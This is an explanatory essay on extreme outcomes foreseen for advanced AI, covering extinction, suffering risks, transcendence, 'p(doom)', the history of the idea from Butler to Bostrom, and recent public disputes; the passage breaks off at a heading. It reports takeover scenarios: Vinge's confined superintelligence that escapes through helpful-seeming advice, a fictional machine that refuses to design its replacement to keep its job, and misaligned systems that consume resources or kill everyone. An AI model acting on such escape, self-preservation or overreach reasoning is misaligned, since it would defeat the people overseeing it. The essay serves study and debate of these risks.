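# Extinction, vast suffering or transcendence: the extreme outcomes foreseen for advanced AI

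## The outcomes and the words used for them

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could end human history or transform it beyond recognition. The outcomes they consider possible include the death of every person, a permanent loss of human control, suffering on an unprecedented scale, and lives free of ageing and scarcity. Some foresee machines replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligent life, and a few would welcome it. Others think these possibilities don't deserve much attention. The people in this debate come from computer science, philosophy, economics and the AI companies, and they often use the same words for different things.

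Most of the scenarios start from superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The outcome then depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its designers or users intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "misalignment" for cases where a system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions although its makers meant well. It treats misuse separately, because there the system may work exactly as designed and the harm comes from the person using it. An aligned system, in this sense, can therefore still do enormous damage if someone misuses it.

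An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering that far exceeds all that has occurred on Earth so far. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. Transcendence is a hoped-for outcome in which AI lets people overcome limits such as ageing, scarcity or biology itself. Succession is the replacement of humanity by AI as the leading form of intelligent life, which some regard as good and others as the worst thing that could happen.

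### Bostrom's and Ord's classifications

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. He kept the new term for dangers both global and terminal, those whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He then divided them into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

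- Bangs are sudden extinctions, by accident or by design. In his AI example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently stop them from becoming posthuman, that is, from developing capacities far beyond those of present humans. A world government that froze technology for good would be a crunch.
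- Shrieks are futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A small group might choose the first superintelligence's goals and so impose its own odd values on everyone.
- Whimpers are slow losses. A posthuman civilisation arises, and then evolutionary competition, or a race to colonise space, wears away the things people value.

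The classes group risks by outcome rather than cause, so badly programmed superintelligence appears twice, as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Under the definition, humanity must also achieve transcendence to avoid existential disaster. A humanity that lived contentedly for a million years without ever becoming posthuman would have suffered such a disaster.

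Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of the definition but reworded it, defining an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the poetically named classes with four based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature come close to the maximum feasible. Human extinction happens before that point. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach it. In flawed realisation, they reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, they reach it in good order but later lose their prospects.

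Bostrom uses "humanity" here to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. One of his examples of flawed realisation is a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence but the machines have no conscious experience, so there might be great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. He classes this as flawed realisation because Earth-originating intelligent life continues, though most people would call it human extinction.

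Toby Ord, also a philosopher, offered a simpler division. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies such catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Permanent rule by machines over living people would count as dystopia if the people's lives were bad enough.

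People could live in a dystopia without seeing it as one. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* highlights what Ord calls a "desired dystopia". His examples include a world that never recognises a key form of injustice, and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

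### Where the categories overlap

People often say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction, perhaps because extinction is, as Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books, the "most striking and most graspable form". But an existential catastrophe can happen without extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a hypothetical totalitarian regime that no one can escape and that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everybody. Most of the loss in this example occurs when the regime becomes inescapable, long before the eruption.

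Suffering risks (s-risks), too, can occur with or without extinction. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, gives four cases. A misaligned AI might wipe out humanity. It might wipe out humanity and then simulate many alien civilisations that suffer. It might fill the universe with severe suffering without human extinction. Or it might keep humans as "pets", which limits their growth but causes no immense suffering. The entry counts s-risks as a kind of existential risk under Bostrom's original wording, and so do Grey and Segerie.

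If an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, suffering as extreme as any s-risk might not count as one. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. Humanity's future would still be open. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, and the s-risks that people worry about in practice mostly involve lasting conditions.

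The hardest overlap is between the best outcomes and the worst. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls this the "Problem of Good Extinction". If people gradually become something better, *Homo sapiens* disappears. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to outgrow their biology, hope for this outcome, but it would count as an existential catastrophe under a definition that equates existential risk with the end of the species.

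The table below sorts six invented futures, some of them adapted from these sources, by three questions that the labels tend to run together.

| Example future | Do people survive? | Who is in control? | How good are the lives lived? | Labels that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and builds machines that feel nothing | No | AI | There are none | Extinction, disempowerment |
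| AI keeps people as comfortable "pets" | Yes | AI | Pleasant but narrow | Disempowerment |
| AI fills space with suffering digital minds and leaves some humans alive | Yes | AI | Terrible for almost all | S-risk, disempowerment |
| A small group uses superintelligence to rule for ever | Yes | A few people | Poor for most | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| People end ageing and scarcity and still make the decisions | Yes | People | Very good | Transcendence |
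| Humans die out peacefully and conscious machines flourish after them | No | AI | Very good, for the machines | Succession, extinction of *Homo sapiens* |

Even the entries in the survival column are open to dispute. Bostrom holds that a successful upload, a human mind copied from a brain into a computer, would keep the original's memories, values and consciousness. A reader who agrees might change the "No" in the last row to "Yes" if the machines there began as uploads. The two rows that say "No" could also be divided further. *Not all extinctions are equal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades extinctions by features such as how much suffering they involve and whether people consent to them.

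### Why "humanity's potential" is a disputed standard

Only the fourth column concerns value, and it largely determines which rows count as catastrophes. Bostrom's first two classes of 2013, extinction and stagnation, rest on descriptive criteria, but flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about which futures are good. He therefore calls the concept of existential risk "in part an evaluative notion".

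A passage in the earlier paper shows how much depends on that judgement. Many people alive now want to live to see a posthuman world. If "desirable" means desirable for them, Bostrom notes, then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead by then (barring life extension or successful freezing of the dead). If it means desirable for whoever comes to exist, an eighty-year delay hardly matters. He calls this a "profound axiological problem" (a problem about what is valuable) and leaves it unsolved.

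On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, lives that might never come to exist also count. Extinction looks enormously bad if one adds up the welfare of everyone who might ever live. Greaves points out that the implications of a person-affecting view are much less clear, and that views giving strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that early extinction is bad at all.

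Another question is whose potential counts. *Are existential risks just about humanity* records Ord's view that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Greaves says that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She adds in a footnote that even replacement by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe, if that AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. This would not reassure someone who cares about human beings in particular.

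People who agreed on values would still have to define "potential", and the obvious definitions fail. One definition is the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this against a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so by this definition no potential has been lost, which seems absurd. Another definition is how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. But many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act that way.

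Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed to drop "potential" and speak of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how likely each is. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves makes the benchmark explicit. Simplified, one version of the test that she considers is

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

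where E is the expected value of the future and α is some large fraction below 1. In words: the event must destroy a large part of what immediate, painless extinction would destroy. Put the future before the dictatorship at 100, and extinction and endless dictatorship both at 0. A regime with a 1% chance of falling leaves an expected value of 1, so 99 of the 100 units have gone, and the event counts. If the chance of escape later disappears, the last unit goes too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept the consequence that this is a second existential catastrophe.

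They also define the opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe", as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. "Existential hope" is the chance of such an event. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in fairy tales. The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe, and transcendence, if it went well, would be another.

The formula still depends on a value judgement, because "value" in it means whatever we care about, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord say. Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that people who are unsure what is good should keep their options open so that wiser descendants can decide. That seems right, but the descendants he describes have far more technology and resources than we do, and a person who expects such power to multiply suffering would not regard acquiring it as a neutral way of waiting.

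Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to the whole enterprise in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt to argue that genocidal thinking begins with attempts to solve existential risk once and for all and to fix a controllable definition of the human. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they refuse to tie value to a species, and Ord deliberately leaves "potential" loosely defined. This doesn't settle the political question of who gets to judge which futures are good.

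### "Doomer" and "p(doom)"

In everyday argument about AI, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely. The label is informal and often hostile. Its earliest well-documented uses come from internet forums of the 2000s about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins its final decline. Forum members who expected industrial society to collapse were called doomers, and some adopted the name themselves. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon character, a despondent young man with a cigarette. It is unclear who first applied the word to AI.

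"P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. The term borrows its notation from probability theory, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. The earliest known use appears to be a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. It remained half-joking shorthand among insiders until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and public warnings from prominent researchers brought it into the newspapers.

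The notation looks precise, but speakers have put quite different events inside the brackets:

- human extinction caused by AI by a certain date, which for some is 2100 and for Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, was the decade after September 2026
- extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers
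- AI takeover, whether or not anyone dies, which Holden Karnofsky discussed in 2022 on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive very soon
- humanity irreversibly messing up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put it in 2023
- an outcome that "turns out catastrophic", the phrase of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose reasoning included people turning the technology against humanity
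- things going "really, really badly", in the words of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025.

A person's p(doom) depends on which outcomes they count as doom. Christiano put the chance of an irreversible mess at about 50% and of AI takeover at about 20%, so a journalist could report either number as his p(doom). Two people could agree on every probability in the table above and still give different answers, because one of them counts the flourishing machines in the last row as doom. Some figures also assume that someone builds superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does. Critics have suggested that quoting a p(doom) mainly signals membership of a group that takes the risk seriously.

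## How hopes and fears about thinking machines developed together, 1863 to 2013

In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer and later a novelist. Butler applied to machines the theory Darwin had published less than four years earlier in *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He added that machines were developing much faster than anything alive, and concluded that people were building their own successors.

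At first Butler makes this sound pleasant. He says the machines will have no greed, envy or guilt. They will need people to build, feed and mend them, so they will treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, and people will probably be better off than before. Then he argues that machines gain ground every day and are bound to rule in the end, and he calls for the immediate destruction of every one of them. He says that any objection that this can't be done only proves that our servitude has begun.

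It is hard to say how much of this Butler meant. He reworked the letter into "The Book of the Machines", part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The people of his imaginary country have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years because of a professor's warning. Butler also gives the professor an opponent, who sees machines as extra limbs that people add to their own bodies, so that better machines improve humans rather than replace them.

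Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh. The factory's manager promises they will make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work and people will live only to perfect themselves. Instead, people stop having children, governments turn robots into soldiers, and the robots kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands. Čapek plainly dreaded the manager's paradise, but he ended the play with two robots in love, whom the builder sends off as a new Adam and Eve.

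Alan Turing, the mathematician who developed the theory of the general-purpose computer, treated Butler's joke as a forecast. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected thinking machines to outstrip people soon after appearing, since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, citing *Erewhon*. He sounded more amused than afraid. He thought intellectuals would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do trying to keep up with them. He was graver in another remark from the same year, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. He said that people would, as a species, "feel greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient by cutting the power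 at strategic moments.

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he compared a learning machine to the enchanted broom of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until the house floods. He warned that such a machine may act too fast for anyone to step in, so its owners had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Wiener still wanted automation, which he hoped would free people from degrading work. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and can only carry out its programmer's intentions. This is a weak answer to Wiener, who feared a machine that would carry out a badly stated intention.

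### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician Irving John Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger, finds the core of Good's argument in a 1959 paper. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, presented the argument in terms of cost. Good thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine.

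Good guessed this would happen in 1978. Medicine would advance so fast that overpopulation became a problem, and cheap robots would put people out of work, but the machines would suggest remedies for both. He wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge.

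The version that everyone quotes came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
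4. Those machines could design better ones still, and in the resulting "intelligence explosion" human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also addressed a problem from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it wants to keep its job. He said the machine could still improve itself by adding new equipment.

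The first three steps are hard to dispute if such a machine can exist. Good did not fully support the fourth, because he did not show that each improvement would make the next one easier. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and its first redesign adds 10 points. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the machine keeps improving but never reaches 120. If every later redesign adds twice as much as the one before, its score explodes, passing 10,000 at the tenth redesign.

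Almost fifty years later, Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, restated Good's argument as a question about the returns a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) called this an open problem. He had already debated it at length with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single system could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread through the economy, as they had in earlier periods of rapid growth.

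Good welcomed the ultraintelligent machine, but with reservations that later writers often leave out. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects this claim with the Second World War, in which computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat. Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100 billion to the world, and Good thought the machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he added that the value might be negative. The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make humanity redundant, and Good also raised the question of whether it could feel pain.

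Good later changed his mind. In an autobiographical fragment of 1998, which the New Statesman (2023) quotes, he wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

### Vinge's two endings

The mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway correctly but avoided its consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence might come through AI, computer networks that "wake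 up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early computers, had used the word in conversation in the 1950s, though apparently for ordinary technological progress.

Vinge's case for the bad outcome starts from competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also didn't think anyone could keep the resulting machine confined. He compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. In one day, the prisoner would have the equivalent of about 2,700 years to think, enough to devise helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free.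 Vinge thought building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would build unrestricted machines.

Vinge considered physical extinction possible but doubted that it was the scariest outcome. A great machine mind might need many components of roughly human intelligence, some of which might only process signals. Others might be quite like people, but so devoted to a single task that we would consider them mad today. They might be the closest thing to humans left.

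The good outcome comes from the same runaway growth in intelligence. If people use computers to raise their own intelligence, they can become their own successors and might live as long as the universe can support them. Vinge had hoped this route would be safer than AI, but he reluctantly admitted that he couldn't show it. Millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human nature, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person.

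Even Vinge's best case troubled him. The minds he imagined could copy themselves, merge and share thoughts directly. This looked like perfect mutual understanding, but it also looked a lot like the worst case, since no separate persons would be left. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different for the usual ideas of good and evil. He thought people would not get to choose whether it happened, though they might influence how it began.

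### Moravec, Kurzweil, Joy and de Garis

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already welcomed both outcomes in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that personal computers would match the human brain's power by about 2030. People might copy their minds into machines, and robots would inherit the world in any case. Moravec regarded these robots as humanity's children, so he thought their taking over was no worse than a new human generation doing so.

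In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and that people and machines would have largely merged by the end of the century. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity itself in 2045. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, contrast his confidence with Vinge's unease. They also report that the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. The comparison seems unfair to Vinge, who listed reasons why the singularity might never happen and described a world without it, in which computer hardware improved more slowly than before and people enjoyed very powerful machines that never woke up.

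Kurzweil's optimism frightened Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who met him in 1998 and read his book before it came out. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy accepted most of the forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large factories, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need mainly knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited harm. Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research. Kurzweil answered that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, and that the work would then go on in secret.

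In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. "Cosmists" would want to build them. "Terrans" would fear that the machines might exterminate humanity, and would rather kill the Cosmists than take the chance. De Garis expected the weapons of the late twenty-first century to kill billions of people, possibly before any artilect existed. He dreaded the war but on the whole sided with the Cosmists.

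### How transhumanists came to study the danger

Vinge's ideas found an eager audience among the Extropians, a loose group that had formed in California around a magazine founded in 1988. They were transhumanists who hoped to abolish ageing, raise human intelligence and eventually leave Earth, and most were optimistic about technology. In September 1998 their email list held a long debate on the singularity, part of which survives in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). The contributors, who included Vinge, Hanson and the nineteen-year-old Yudkowsky, discussed among other things whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

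Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence. By his own later account, he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it, so only speed mattered. He began to plan for the possibility that there was no objective right for it to discover. In that case the machine would have only the goals its makers had given it, deliberately or by accident. Over the next few years he came to think that all minds work this way, and that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone if its makers had not solved the problem of giving it the right goals. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

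The institute changed its aims more slowly than its founder. According to Burden and colleagues, Yudkowsky's early work there aimed to make a "Friendly AI" that would refine its own idea of friendliness from experience. In 2004 he proposed that such a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues cannot tell exactly when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and began to concentrate on its dangers. Late in 2012 it handed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, and soon afterwards it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It remained hopeful about what advanced AI could do. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then on its staff, argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything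 people value, but that a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously.

Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk opened this debate to academic philosophers, belonged to the same circle. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. That year he also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) recounts that by 2001 he was writing about existential risks as things that might interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. This explains why his definition counts a failure to become posthuman as a disaster. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) applied the same outlook to the immense number of future lives at stake. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

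Most of the first people to organise against the danger badly wanted the technology. A critic may find this suspicious, since the founders of AI safety never seriously considered doing without superintelligence. But it is also evidence against the idea that the fear came from a dislike of technology. Yudkowsky lost his confidence because of an argument about goals, and with it the project to which he had devoted his life.

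### When suffering became a separate worry

Transhumanists were also hopeful at first about ending suffering. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, had argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology should abolish suffering in all sentient life. Bostrom's early classification included terrible futures but grouped them with other ways of losing humanity's potential, so a reader could easily assume that preventing extinction would also reduce suffering.

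Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who came to the subject through concern for wild animals, argued in "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering" (2011) that a civilisation that survives and colonises space may multiply suffering enormously. It might carry wildlife to other planets, along with the hunger and disease of life in nature. It might run detailed simulations of beings that can suffer. Its computers might also contain what he called suffering subroutines, small parts of larger programs that have bad experiences while they do useful work. For someone who gives priority to reducing suffering, saving humanity from extinction might then make the future worse.

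The two worries separated at this point, because reducing the risk of extinction could increase the risk of vast suffering. In 2013 Tomasik and others set up the Foundational Research Institute to study how to reduce such suffering. People at the institute began using the term "s-risk" in essays and talks in about 2016 and 2017. They modelled it on "x-risk", presenting their concern as closely related to the older one, although the two could call for opposite policies.

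### Cave and Dihal's four pairs

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, published a survey of about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear: immortality with inhumanity, ease with obsolescence, gratification with alienation, and dominance with uprising. They argue that which of the two comes true depends on whether people keep control.

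Vinge gives the best support for the first pair. He thought that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person, and that a mind that kept growing would eventually have little fellow feeling for whoever it had once been. If so, the growth that makes endless life worth having also ends the original person, and keeping control would not prevent that. But the argument applies only to extremely long lives, so it doesn't affect someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing and give her another century.

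Ease and obsolescence are even more closely linked. In *R.U.R.* goods are nearly free because nobody needs human labour, which also means that nobody needs humans. But being unnecessary is not always a misfortune. Much depends on who owns the machines and what people find to do. Čapek expected idleness to ruin people, and Good thought the machines could help with the problems they caused.

Most of these texts cover only briefly gratification and alienation, the hope that machines will satisfy people's desires and the fear that people will then stop needing one another. Kurzweil forecast artificial companions and lovers and saw them as a gain. The fear is clearer in fiction, for instance in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people live alone in underground cells and a machine provides everything. In this case the hope can come true without the fear doing so, since a person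 can enjoy a machine's company and keep her friends.

Competition links the hope of dominance to the fear of uprising. Vinge, and Good late in life, expected people to build machines they could not control because a rival would otherwise build them first. An uprising still requires control to fail, and that claim needs proof. If control holds, the machine owners' hope of dominance is a threat to everyone else, and Cave and Dihal's emphasis on whether "people" keep control tends to hide this.

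Some fears in this history do not fit the scheme well. Neither Wiener's broom nor the machine in Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment rebels. Bostrom's machine turns the Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make paperclips. Moravec would deny that the last pair contains a fear, provided the machines were worthy heirs. Tomasik's suffering subroutines fit none of the four pairs, because all four concern what machines might do for or to people.

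## How the argument became a public controversy, 2014 to 2026

Before 2014, most people who argued about superintelligence were transhumanists, philosophers or readers of science fiction. That year Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gave the subject a definite problem. He called it the control problem, which is how to make sure that a machine much more intelligent than people does what they want. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant. Most of them fly off to look for an owl egg. A few stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and find it very hard without one to practise on.

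Butler, Turing and Vinge had all described a machine takeover as something that would probably just happen. In Bostrom's version the outcome depended on whether researchers solved a problem in time, and this appealed to people with money and laboratories. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter that thousands of people signed, including many AI researchers. The signatories praised AI's potential benefits and asked for research on making it robust and beneficial. They did not have to believe that AI might kill everyone, and they did not ask for a slowdown.

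The same worry led to the creation of another large laboratory, OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), its founders set it up in 2015 because they thought a nonprofit would look after human-level AI better than Google, which then had the leading laboratory. OpenAI's leaders later decided that it was safest to release the technology widely and quickly, so that users would expose its flaws. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

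### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, who had incorporated an AI company that month. The letter listed risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to machine minds that might replace us. No laboratory paused. Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, and he argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs.

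The next public statement was much less demanding. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked it beside pandemics and nuclear war.

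Ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war made the fear of it respectable, because governments already stockpile vaccines and negotiate arms treaties, and people take officials who worry about those dangers seriously. The signers claimed the same standing for AI without having to agree on how large the danger was, since a priority "alongside" another need not be equal to it. But the comparison is uneven, because pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed large numbers of people, and scientists can study how. Few specialists expect either to kill everyone, so the signers used the credibility of two proven dangers to support a more extreme claim than most experts make about either.

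The sentence left out how likely extinction was, when it might come, how it would happen and what anyone should do about it, so a person who feared terrorists with an AI-designed virus could sign alongside one who feared a misaligned superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. This is a fair point, but the brevity also let company heads sign without promising to change anything. The sentence also omitted futures in which people survive but lose control or suffer greatly, and the reasons for building the technology at all.

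OpenAI's leaders had addressed that last question a week earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* summarises a post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned about systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". They wanted the public to decide democratically on their limits and goals, and they defended building superintelligence despite the risks for its possible benefits to people.

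Governments responded to the fear in November 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

By then the warnings had organised opponents. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, the charitable movement many people in AI safety belonged to. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon and his allies argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, and that people should speed it up. They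 said they had no particular preference for biological intelligence over other kinds.

Even if the universe does tend towards greater use of energy, it doesn't follow that people should help it along. The founders are also indifferent to biology, so some of these "optimists" would, like Moravec, accept machines replacing humanity.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the movement's ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He listed "existential risk" as an enemy idea, along with sustainability and tech ethics, and named Beff Jezos among the patron saints of techno-optimism. His most important argument was that AI would save lives, so slowing it down would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". That charge applied to people who saw themselves as protecting humanity. Andreessen has a point about the harm of delay,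 but it settles the matter only if the technology stays under control, and he gives no argument that it would.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered a month later with "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defence. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be much more careful with superintelligence. His proposal got less attention than the quarrel. The accelerationists gained influence in Washington, and at a summit in Paris in February 2025, the new American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

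### A dated scenario and a trade book

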